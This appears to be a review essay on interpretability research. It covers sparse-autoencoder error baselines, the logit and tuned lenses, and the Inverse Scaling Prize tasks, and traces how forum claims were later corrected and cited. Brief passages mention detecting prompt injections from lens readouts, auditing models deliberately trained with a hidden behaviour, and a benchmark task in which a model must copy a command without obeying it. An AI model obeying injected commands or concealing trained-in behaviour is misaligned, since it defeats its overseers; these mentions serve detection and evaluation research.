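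Gurnee then checked some mundane explanations. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, a known side effect of the penalty on coefficients. When he shortened the original activation by the same amount without changing its direction, the predictions hardly changed, so the damage came from the error in direction. Another possibility was that an SAE's errors are similar on neighbouring tokens and add up, while random errors partly cancel. To test this, he replaced only the 32nd token's activation and tracked the predictions for the next 16 tokens. The damage was smaller overall, but at the 32nd token the SAE reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random point. The same was true at the next token, except in layer 11.

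The whole distribution had shifted, so a few terrible reconstructions didn't account for the average. Individual tokens still varied a great deal. For each of several tokens in layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random points and compared the damage they did with the damage done by the SAE reconstruction. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many did much more. He found no obvious pattern in which tokens were worst, and rare tokens were no worse than common ones. But a token with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others.

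The result was much weaker for a second set of SAEs, which another group had trained on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. The ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7, so in at least one layer the SAE did slightly less damage than the random point. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect, because replacing one layer's contribution disturbs the model less than replacing the running total. That explains why the damage would be smaller in absolute terms, but it's less clear why the ratio should fall, since the random point also disturbs the model less.

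### Doubts in the post and under it

Gurnee's summary makes his takeaways conditional on replication ("Assuming others replicate"), and near the end he asks readers to try their own models. He writes that he is not yet sure why the gap exists. His first hypothesis is that the random point is a bad baseline. He also suggests that the SAEs may have had too little training, that some features may be too dense or too nonlinear for an SAE to represent, and that the effect may be a quirk of GPT-2. His plans for future work begin with checking the result on other SAEs and making sure the baseline is sensible.

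The post makes its claim more boldly at the top. The title and first sentence call SAE errors pathological, qualified only by "empirically", and the summary gives the result for all layers without mentioning the attention SAEs. Gurnee also recommends that researchers adopt the comparison as a standard test of SAEs and look for training methods that close the gap. A hurried reader could easily conclude that SAEs have a defect and that the post provides a number for measuring it.

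Several commenters questioned the baseline. One was surprised by the result but guessed that noise of equal length was somehow an unfair comparison, and thought this more likely than SAEs being fundamentally broken. Another quoted Gurnee's first hypothesis and asked whether it was simply the answer.

In the most interesting comment, a reader argued that a high KL divergence is mild evidence that the SAE works. The argument started from superposition, the theory that a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. The features then interfere with each other slightly, so the model needs some way to ignore small disturbances. A random vector is spread thinly over thousands of features, and its effect on nearly all of them is small enough to be ignored. But if an SAE has found the model's real features and gets their strengths slightly wrong, its error is concentrated on a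 few directions that matter, and the predictions change a lot. The commenter said they had thought about it for less than ten minutes. Gurnee liked the argument but replied that it seemed to predict consistently bad reconstructions, whereas his varied widely.

One commenter also tried a partial replication on the attention and MLP (feed-forward) outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, matching the random vectors to the SAE reconstructions by angle instead of distance. For the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, the result was reversed. The random vectors caused a KL divergence of apparently about 2.6, compared with 0.46 for the SAE. The commenter thought both results were probably correct, because that layer is unusually fragile. The replication did not test the residual stream, where Gurnee found his main result.

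### Why the result depends on the baseline

Noise can be random in many ways in a 768-dimensional space. Gurnee used isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others.

Suppose a model has activations with 100 dimensions, and only one direction affects its output. Isotropic noise puts, on average, 1% of its squared length in that direction. If that direction accounts for 30% of the variance in the model's real activations, noise with the same covariance as those activations puts an average of 30% there. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the matched noise increases KL divergence about 30 times as much as isotropic noise at the same distance from x.

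An SAE whose error put 3% of its squared length in the important direction would do three times the damage of isotropic noise but a tenth of the damage of matched noise. A researcher could therefore truthfully report that the SAE is better or worse than random, depending on which type of noise they compared it with.

Gurnee gave the example of a space of 1,000 dimensions in which the activations occupy only 500 and the model mostly ignores the rest. Half the squared length of isotropic noise then falls in the ignored dimensions. If the SAE's error is equally random but stays within the 500 useful dimensions, it does about twice as much damage as the noise, a ratio near the bottom of the range he measured. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 4.5 would require the model to ignore about 78% of its dimensions. Real models don't divide their dimensions so neatly into used and unused, but uneven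 activations could produce ratios of this size even if nothing is wrong with the SAE.

Isotropic noise is still the right comparison for testing whether two errors of equal length can do very different damage, which matters because training treats every direction as equally important. Gurnee showed that they can, and concluded that reducing the distance between activations and their reconstructions may not make the reconstructions more faithful. That conclusion stands even if uneven activations explain his ratios, because the unevenness is what makes distance a poor guide. But calling the errors pathological implies that they are worse than one should expect from any error of that size in the space the activations actually occupy, and a comparison with isotropic noise can't show that.

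### A better kind of noise

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had already used matched noise in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, a forum post about a related question. They sampled artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and found that isotropic directions behaved too differently to be a good baseline. They then pushed an activation towards either one of these artificial activations or another real one. Pushing towards the real ones changed the output sooner, which they took as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to its own features.

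*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, identifies a flaw in this setup. Pushing x towards a target y means moving along y − x, which contains −x. Halfway along, the activation is 0.5x + 0.5y, so the output changes both because half of y has been added and because half of x has been removed. An error that doesn't erase x would look mild compared with this noise, for a reason unrelated to SAEs.

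To fix this, they took two other activations, y and z, and moved x in the direction y − z. In one version y and z were artificial activations, and in the other they were real. Both versions keep the uneven spread of real activations without subtracting x. If activations are sums of features, y − z is also a sum of features, some with a negative sign.

On the same model and a similar amount of text, Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing −x did change the output more than those without it. Once they removed −x, real and artificial activations gave almost the same result, so the subtraction probably caused much of the effect that the earlier post had attributed to sensitivity. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying he was now less confident in that result. Both new kinds of noise still did more damage than isotropic noise, as expected from the concern about Gurnee's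 baseline.

Lee and Heimersheim then reran Gurnee's test with Bloom's SAEs and with others of varying sparsity. With isotropic noise, they reproduced his result that the SAE reconstruction changed the predictions significantly more than the noise did. With the new noise, the average KL divergence was "generally closer" to the SAE's, though this varied considerably by layer. In layer 6, the two were nearly the same for most of the SAEs. They present these results in charts and words, without a ratio to compare with Gurnee's 2.2 to 4.5. They conclude that the errors are "no longer pathologically high" by this standard.

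The same correction also affected a result that had favoured SAEs. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had reported in April 2024 that pushing an activation along one of an SAE's learned directions changed the output more than a random push, which suggested that SAEs find directions the model uses. Lindsey's random pushes were also isotropic. Some SAE directions had more effect than the new noise and others had less, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity. Isotropic noise has so little effect that comparisons with it had made the SAEs' directions look more important and their errors look more harmful.

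Lee and Heimersheim also looked at end-to-end SAEs, which train partly on the KL divergence of the model's predictions and so target the gap Gurnee wanted to close. These SAEs generally have a large distance error but a small KL divergence, which also suggests that the size of an error doesn't determine how much it damages the predictions. But the model barely reacted to pushes along their error directions until the pushes exceeded a length of about 50, when it reacted sharply. The average distance between two real activations is about 82. In the forum version of the paper, they suspect that end-to-end SAEs keep the KL divergence low by exploiting regions of the space that real activations don't occupy. If so, a developer could close the gap and end up with a less useful SAE.

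### How far the correction goes

Lee and Heimersheim studied only GPT-2 small, so they could not test Gurnee's suggestion that the effect is specific to that model. They relied on averages over 2 million tokens, and the differences between kinds of noise were less clear for individual tokens. Averages would also hide the very bad reconstructions that Gurnee found alongside the ordinary ones. They also considered their artificial activations less than ideal, because real activations probably form clusters that a smooth distribution misses. The variation between layers remains unexplained.

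Researchers could also disagree about what a fair baseline should contain. The new noise adds pieces of unrelated activations to x. If an SAE's errors do about as much harm as that noise, they are unremarkable but not harmless. Someone who expects an SAE to lose the least important parts of an activation first might still be disappointed.

There seems to be no published reply to the paper. The correction itself appeared on a forum, LessWrong, in September 2024, about a month before the paper. According to the forum version's acknowledgements, Gurnee helped with the early analysis and gave feedback on the results, but this doesn't establish that he agrees with the conclusion. The forum version is slightly more careful than the paper, because its opening summary says that some variability between layers remains, while the paper mentions this only in the results and not in the abstract.

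### Citations of the claim and its correction

Lee and Heimersheim cite Gurnee's post without qualification for a finding they go on to revise. They write that SAE reconstructions alter a model's output much more than random changes of the same size, and that this puzzled the interpretability community, with the post as a numbered reference. They don't mention GPT-2 or the type of noise in that sentence. This does little harm because they give both details within a page, but an author who copied only the sentence would spread the claim in its broadest form. Heimersheim and Mendel had cited the same post more carefully, noting in brackets that it compared SAE errors with a "naive random direction".

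*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, which Heimersheim co-wrote, credits Gurnee and describes his measurement without using the word "pathological". It says that he replaced activations "at an early layer", although he tested every layer, and it omits the variation between layers. Its next paragraph adds a correction, reporting that Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors were not pathologically large compared with more realistic baselines.

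Two of these three works correct or qualify the claim, but Heimersheim is an author of all three, so they are weak evidence that the correction reached anyone else. It did reach Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), whose *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* was peer reviewed and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In reviewing earlier work, they write that Gurnee "finds that SAE reconstruction errors are pathological", and explain that the errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. This is another attributed citation, as it omits the model and Gurnee's doubts. Their next sentence reports the improved baseline.

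That second sentence goes too far in the other direction, because Engels and colleagues write that the effect "disappears" with the new noise, whereas Lee and Heimersheim found that the two averages were closer, with considerable differences between layers. Engels and colleagues cite the LessWrong version, whose summary includes the qualification. They also credit Heimersheim and Mendel with the finding, but that post never tested SAE errors. This is close to what Greenberg called a dead end citation, although the post did warn against isotropic noise.

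The bibliography lists Gurnee's post as appearing "In AI Alignment Forum, pp. 16", the form authors use for a paper in conference proceedings. A reader who didn't recognise the forum's name could easily think referees had approved the post.

### Structure in the errors

Engels and colleagues also have their own evidence on whether SAE errors are random, and it doesn't depend on a choice of noise. They tested how well an SAE's error can be predicted from x, the activation it was reconstructing, by finding the single matrix b that makes b·x as close to the error as possible on average. If the errors were noise unrelated to x, the best matrix would predict almost none of their variance on new data.

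They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, all larger and newer than GPT-2, with SAEs that other teams had released. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 long passages, fitted the matrix on 150,000 and tested it on the rest. The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The length of the error was easier to predict, and a linear formula generally explained 70% to 95% of the variance in its square. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, much as Gurnee's bad tokens were bad at several layers.

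This supports the weaker claim that SAE errors are systematic. Gurnee also makes this claim, in the same sentence of his takeaways that calls the errors pathological, but the two descriptions need different evidence, because a method that is working as intended can make fully predictable errors. Principal component analysis, for example, compresses data by keeping the directions along which they vary most and dropping the others. The dropped part is an exact linear function of the input, so a matrix like b would predict all of it. An SAE that hasn't yet learned some features will also leave a partly predictable error.

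The part of the error that the matrix can't predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, is more worrying for people who hope to perfect SAEs. In the middle layers they examined, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew, provided the number of active directions stayed the same. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its directions were slightly harder to interpret. Choosing the coefficients with a more powerful search reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of something other than unlearned features. In the abstract in the journal's record of the paper, they go further and propose a type of "introduced error", which would mean that the SAE itself creates some of the error.

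Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a little extra for the linear part, so the nonlinear error was not unusually destructive in this test. They did not repeat Gurnee's comparison with random noise, so we can't tell from their results whether his ratios would hold in these models.

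They also found that the predictable part of the error points partly along x, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Replacing x with SAE(x) therefore subtracts some of x, which Lee and Heimersheim's new baseline avoids doing. If GPT-2's SAEs do the same, noise that also subtracted a little of x would match their errors more closely. It would presumably do more damage than y − z, which would make the SAE errors look even more ordinary.

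Papers have also started to cite the evidence for systematic errors loosely. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs trained on specialised subjects, states that much of the reconstruction error remains linearly predictable, "indicating unlearned structured features", and cites Engels and colleagues without qualification. This presents a hypothesis as an established explanation. Engels and colleagues did measure the predictability, but they only hypothesised that the missing features are in the predictable part, and their percentages varied almost fivefold between SAEs. The same paragraph of *Resurrecting the Salmon* gives a plainer measure of the damage, which requires no comparison with random noise. In work at OpenAI, GPT-4 with a very large SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

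## The logit lens and the claim that models guess early and refine

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong post from August 2020. Papers mostly cite the post for the method, but they often repeat its claim that models guess early and refine, sometimes in the same sentence that defines the method. Later experiments support the claim about refinement, but a model's apparent guesses in its early layers depend a good deal on which lens the experimenter uses.

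### Reading a prediction early

A language model normally makes its prediction once, after the last layer. It normalises the final activation, which puts the numbers on a standard scale, and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_U. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to each logit and divides by the total to get probabilities. Every layer's activation has the same number of entries, so an experimenter can do all this at any layer:

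logits = W_U · LN(h)

Here h is the activation and LN is the normalisation. Suppose a model has two layers, activations with two entries, and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of W_U are (0, 2) for "the", (2, 0) for "Paris" and (1, 0) for "London", and the normalisation divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries. The text so far is "The capital of France is". Layer 1 produces (1, 7), and layer 2 adds (6, −6) to it.

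| Layer | Activation | Normalised | "the" | "Paris" | "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| 2 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 7% | 75% | 18% |

The logits for layer 1 are 2.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which give the percentages in the first row. That row is what the model would have predicted without layer 2. The second row is the model's actual prediction.

### One model and three texts

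nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers and 1,600 entries in each activation. The post shows three texts: 20 tokens from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, a pair of sentences in which the word "plasma" recurs, and a passage that repeats itself over and over. A notebook published with the post has more examples and lets readers try their own. The evidence consists of plots for particular texts, with no averages over a larger sample.

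Many of the intermediate guesses were wrong but plausible. The lens gave "enormous" and "massive" at some layers after "GPT-3, an", and it gave "oreceptor" after "an aut" before reaching the correct "oregressive". nostalgebraist described a general trend from nonsense in the earliest layers, through "shallow guesses" such as words of the right part of speech, to better guesses, though some of these phases are sometimes absent. In this account, GPT has a "pretty good guess" by the middle layers, which later layers seem to refine. nostalgebraist also suggested, more speculatively, that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", and warned that the lens shows only some of what is in an activation.

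nostalgebraist originally claimed that the model discards its input almost at once, based on a sharp drop in the KL divergence from the final prediction after the first layer. In the comments, two readers suggested also measuring the divergence from the input. It jumped by much less, and nostalgebraist added a long section admitting that the original picture was misleading. The overview at the top still has the earlier claim. Another reader pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older Google model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before, and asked people to cite both.

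### Why a readable guess may go unused

In the toy model, the readouts look as if layer 2 revises an earlier guess, but layer 2 could produce "Paris" without using the guess "the" at all. Suppose the activations have a third entry, which every row of W_U multiplies by zero. Layer 1 could record there that the text is about France, and the lens would not show it, apart from a change in overall scale. Layer 2 could then read only that entry and add (6, −6) to the other two, whatever they contained.

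A different layer 2 might read the second entry, detect a poor guess and cancel it. The two models would give identical readouts on this prompt. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the second entry after layer 1 and see whether that changes what layer 2 adds. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents such techniques to non-experts, makes the same two points about real models: later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

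In the original post's "plasma" example, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The earlier layers must have carried the information needed to copy the word, in a form that the lens did not pick up at that position.

nostalgebraist also explained how the lens could fail completely. A model could rotate its activations at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, in which case multiplying an early activation by W_U would produce nonsense. GPT-2 adds each layer's output to a running total, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout. Nothing forces a model to do so.

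### Models on which the lens fails

In a note added to the post in May 2021, nostalgebraist linked a new notebook applying the lens to other models, including GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. Nostalgebraist also mentioned a variant of the method that "dramatically helps with interpreting some models", but did not name them. Aryaman Arora, commenting on a later LessWrong post, summarised the notebook's results more bluntly, saying that the lens was decent on GPT-2 models of various sizes but "basically useless" on GPT-Neo, where it gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. Arora added that the results were a bit better for larger GPT-Neo models.

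Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found more failures. When they applied nostalgebraist's variant, which runs the activation through the model's last layer before decoding it, to the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the plain lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. nostalgebraist had reported that GPT-2's readouts "almost never look like the input", so at least that part of the original finding does not carry over to other models.

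Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias. They averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. For the GPT-Neo model, it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means the lens gives a typical token about a sixteenth of the probability that the model's final output gives it. For comparison, the bias between a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, was 0.0068 bits.

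That comparison is between two finished models, so one would expect a small number. But a lack of information in early layers can't explain the lens's bias, because a predictor that ignored the text and always gave each token its average final probability would have a bias of zero. Belrose and colleagues conclude that one can't read the sequence of guesses as a belief updating on new evidence, since a rational belief should not move in a direction an observer can predict.

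### The tuned lens

The fix proposed by Belrose and colleagues is to learn a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = W_U · LN(A·h + b)

The vector b represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those that W_U takes as input. Training adjusts only A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's, over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. In the toy model, if layer 2 added (6, −6) to every activation, training could set b to (6, −6), and the lens would then output "Paris" at layer 1.

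The researchers tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens consistently predicted text better than the logit lens and had much lower bias. They also ran a causal test, which readouts alone can't provide, of whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for directions in the activation whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed those directions from the model's activations. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

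In another experiment, they used the readouts to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. On a set of yes/no questions, one detector scored a perfect 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. A method that used no lens also scored 1.00, so the result is stronger evidence of a difference between the lenses than of a need for one.

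Because a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, it can output an answer that the model has not yet computed. If the third entry in the toy activation marked the topic as France, the lens could learn to turn that mark into "Paris" at layer 1. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the tuned lens with revealing that factual information "often emerges much earlier" than the logit lens suggests. That is true if "emerges" means that a linear map can recover the answer, but the model may not have formed the prediction by then.

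### Citations for the tool and for the finding

Papers that cite the post only for the tool are mostly accurate, and several recent ones add a warning or a check:

- *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the tuned lens as the remedy for activations that don't line up with the output matrix.
- *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) calls the logit lens "an early-stage technique" and uses the tuned lens as the more reliable option.
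- *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes its readouts as "suggestive rather than causal evidence".
- *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the lens with trained classifiers and causal experiments.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeats its analysis with a tuned lens and finds no sign that the choice matters much, in an exploratory check with one random seed.

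Papers can still get details of the method wrong. *LLM Microscope* and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both leave the normalisation out of the formula. In the toy model this would make the layer 1 logits 14, 2 and 1, so "the" would still be the most probable token, but its probability would rise from 86% to above 99.99%. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) also omits the normalisation, and cites nostalgebraist as the precedent for using activations before it. But the post used them after normalisation, leaving out only a learned rescaling that normally follows. The Aya-23 study discards probabilities below 0.1, so if its code matches its formula, the mistake could affect which tokens it counts.

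Papers usually repeat the finding in less noticeable ways. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) cites nostalgebraist for a technique that gives insight into representations "as model layers iteratively refine predictions", so its description of the tool already includes refinement. The paper then states that "a model" forms the correct next token roughly in the middle layers, but its experiments used GPT-2, the family on which the lens was known to work.

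Teaching materials go further. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page, says the lens "opened a window into the progressive refinement of representations". COAI Research's *Tutorial 1*, written for beginners, calls the post "the original paper" and says its core findings "generalize across transformer architectures", though the layer numbers will likely differ. That claim would cover GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, which are all transformers. Calling the post a paper is also closer to Greenberg's back door invention than citing it as a forum post would be.

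Belrose and colleagues give a better example of such a citation. In two sentences, they make the scope of the finding clear by stating that nostalgebraist found a roughly steady convergence in GPT-2 and that the logit lens failed on GPT-Neo.

### Whether Llama-2 works in English

Some papers use the lens as their main evidence. The best known is *Do Llamas Work in English?*, in which Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Meta's Llama-2 models, trained mostly on English, use English internally when given other languages. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur", and the model had to supply the Chinese word for "flower". The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent directly from the lens.

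In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the logit lens spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary for the first 40. English words such as "flower" then dominated until layer 70, and the correct Chinese word took over in the last ten. Wendler and colleagues chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because a lens trained to reproduce the final Chinese answer would tend to erase any English stage before it.

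"Do Llamas Work in English?" found that in Llama-2's middle layers, most of each activation pointed in directions that have little effect on the output tokens. It therefore proposed that the model works in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than concluding simply that the model thinks in English. Its limitations section notes that the lens shows only how an activation bears on the next token, but it doesn't mention the models on which the lens had failed.

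The lens could favour English tokens, in which case it would show an English stage whether or not the model had one. One of the paper's own results eases this worry a little. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English or even ahead of it, so the lens does not always show English first.

A few months later, *Getting More from Less* (2024) lost the distinction between concepts and words when it cited Wendler and colleagues as evidence that Llama-2 has "explicit English output in its latent states". Schut and colleagues extended the method to newer models in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), using the lens to check whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared at an earlier layer. They found this most often in Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual model they tested, and less often in Aya-23-35B.

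*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tests the logit lens itself on up to 12 models and 27 languages. It compares the logit lens with the tuned lens and a third method, all applied to the same activations. The third method learns which region of the activation space each language tends to occupy, then checks which region a new activation falls in, without decoding any words.

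Part of the original result held up. In a translation task like Wendler's, Llama-2 again kept a relatively high probability on English words, and two more multilingual models did so less. But on open-ended prompts with no English in them, the logit lens gave substantially more weight to English than either of the other methods, and the gap was widest for models of middling multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. Bayazit and colleagues don't declare any method correct, and they suspect that the tuned lens biases readouts towards the final language, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. Their evidence does rule out quoting a logit lens readout as a direct observation of the language a model works in.

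### Evidence for guessing and for refining

Some of the best evidence for refinement comes from experiments that don't use a lens. In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues tested whether each layer of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters moves the activation in a direction that improves the prediction. Every layer did so at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak in absolute terms but far stronger than chance. They also deleted the model's 32 layers one at a time, and only deleting the first did noticeable damage. We would expect this if most layers make small adjustments to a shared running total.

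Csordás, Manning and Potts reached a similar conclusion about the later layers in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). They found that layers in the second half of a model have little influence on the computations that follow. Logit lens readouts began to converge on the final prediction at about the same depth, so the lens results match an independent measurement in the layers where the lens works best.

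The claim that models guess early is harder to establish. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested it in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* on four models, including the GPT-2 that nostalgebraist had used. They say nostalgebraist's post "briefly mentioned" refinement without quantitative evidence. "Briefly mentioned" is an understatement, since the post's overview includes refinement, but the post's plots do cover only a few texts.

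In a test of the tuned lens on Wikipedia passages, the early guesses were mostly very common words. In Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer, compared with about a third of final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early guesses. Words like "the" settled around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20. So whether a model has a "pretty good guess" by the middle layers depends on the word it is about to produce.

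When Gupta and colleagues switched to the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early guesses instead of common ones. They attribute this to the logit lens's inability to decode early layers, which is plausible given its record. But the tuned lens is biased toward common tokens, because when an activation contains little information about the next token, the best a trained lens can do is predict from overall word frequencies. The early guesses of common tokens might therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

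They offer two replies. The first is that common words dominate only in the early layers, although the training is the same for every layer. This reply is weak, because a fallback would appear exactly where information is scarce. The second is that when they trained a lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most common top guess in early layers. This reply is better, but it concerns what an activation contains and doesn't show whether later layers use the guess.

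In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues intervened on the models by taking the activation from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserting it, at the same layer, into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. In three of the four models, all but Llama3-8B, the switch happened near the layer the tuned lens had predicted. The readouts therefore track a real change in the model's upcoming answer, at least for questions with a fixed set of answers.

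### Where the readouts can be trusted

Recent advice is to rely on the upper layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the logit lens's output as highly informative in the final third of a network and often gibberish in earlier layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) gives an example from fake-news detectors that must answer with a single letter. The top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word rather than a permitted letter, so the study looks for its signal in the upper layers.

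A lens can score better without being more informative. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an unreviewed forum post, describes an attempt to reproduce a newer lens. One version scored better than the lens it was compared with at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all the prompts, all generic filler. Comparing lenses by a single score can miss this, so it helps to print the actual tokens.

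The most direct check is to use a model whose behaviour the experimenter already knows. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour. In two case studies, the lens produced tokens that pointed to this behaviour, and did so more clearly in the versions that had kept more of their general abilities, which the experimenters had expected to be harder to audit. One of the two comparisons used ten samples, and the lens can only produce words, so it is well suited to detecting a behaviour tied to a particular word, such as a brand name.

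## Inverse scaling: tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They announced eleven winners in two LessWrong posts, and most of the declines appeared in several families of models. But researchers at Google then tested an existing model larger than any the group had tried, and performance on more than half of the tasks improved again.

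### The contest and its judges

"Scale" here mostly means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. As compute increases, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, define inverse scaling as performance on a task getting worse as this error falls. They had reason to expect it because a model that learns to predict human writing has to predict the mistakes in it too, so a better predictor might copy more of them.

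*Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, NYU's call for entries, offered a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes. Contestants had to send at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on it. The organisers then ran the tasks on other models, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that contestants could not have fitted their questions to the quirks of every model.

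| Family | Number of parameters |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 124 million to 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 350 million to 175 billion |
| Anthropic's research models | 1.6 million to 52 billion |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 44 million to 280 billion |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 400 million to 70 billion |
| OPT (Meta) | 125 million to 175 billion |

They also tested versions of GPT-3 and of Anthropic's models that the developers had tuned to follow instructions.

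A panel of volunteer reviewers scored each entry from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how clear and how surprising the decline was, and the organisers made the final decisions. Crowd workers also answered at least 50 questions from each winning task and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. This helped rule out mislabelled answers, which can make larger models appear to do worse.

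Most forum experiments get much less scrutiny than this. Still, the panel judged datasets and plots against a contest rubric, and no referee had yet reviewed a paper drawing general conclusions from them. A third prize, the lowest, required only a roughly steady decline on some public and some private models, while the grand prize required a decline on every model tested. Nobody won the grand prize or a second prize, mainly because the entries had not shown convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world. The organisers gave four third prizes in Round 1 and seven in Round 2, from 99 submissions.

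### The eleven winners

| Task | What the model has to do | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistake | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence containing a command without obeying it | Strong prior |
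| Modus Tollens | Accept the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Unwanted imitation |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Distractor task |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures instead of decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would help answer a question | Distractor task |
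| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after several with the same answer and one with a different answer | Misleading examples |

The causes are the organisers' hypotheses. A strong prior is a pattern learned in training that overrides the prompt, and a distractor task is an easier task that a model can perform instead of the real one. NeQA and Hindsight Neglect won in Round 1, as did earlier versions of Resisting Correction and Redefine.

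Larger models did worse on Memo Trap in nearly every model family, but the results for Repetitive Algebra were very mixed. Modus Tollens produced some of the most dramatic plots, with small models scoring near 100% and large ones near 0%, but the right answer to every question was "Yes". Models that became more likely to answer "No" as they grew would produce the same plot without getting any worse at logic. A commenter pointed this out under the Round 2 announcement, *inverse scaling prize second round winners* (2023), and McKenzie and colleagues list it as a limitation in their paper.

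The announcement also contained a slip that the paper fixes. One NeQA question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". The organisers wrote that larger models miss the negation and so tend to answer "pigeon", but that is the correct answer. A model that missed the "not" would answer "dog", as in the paper.

### Two rules for judging a bet

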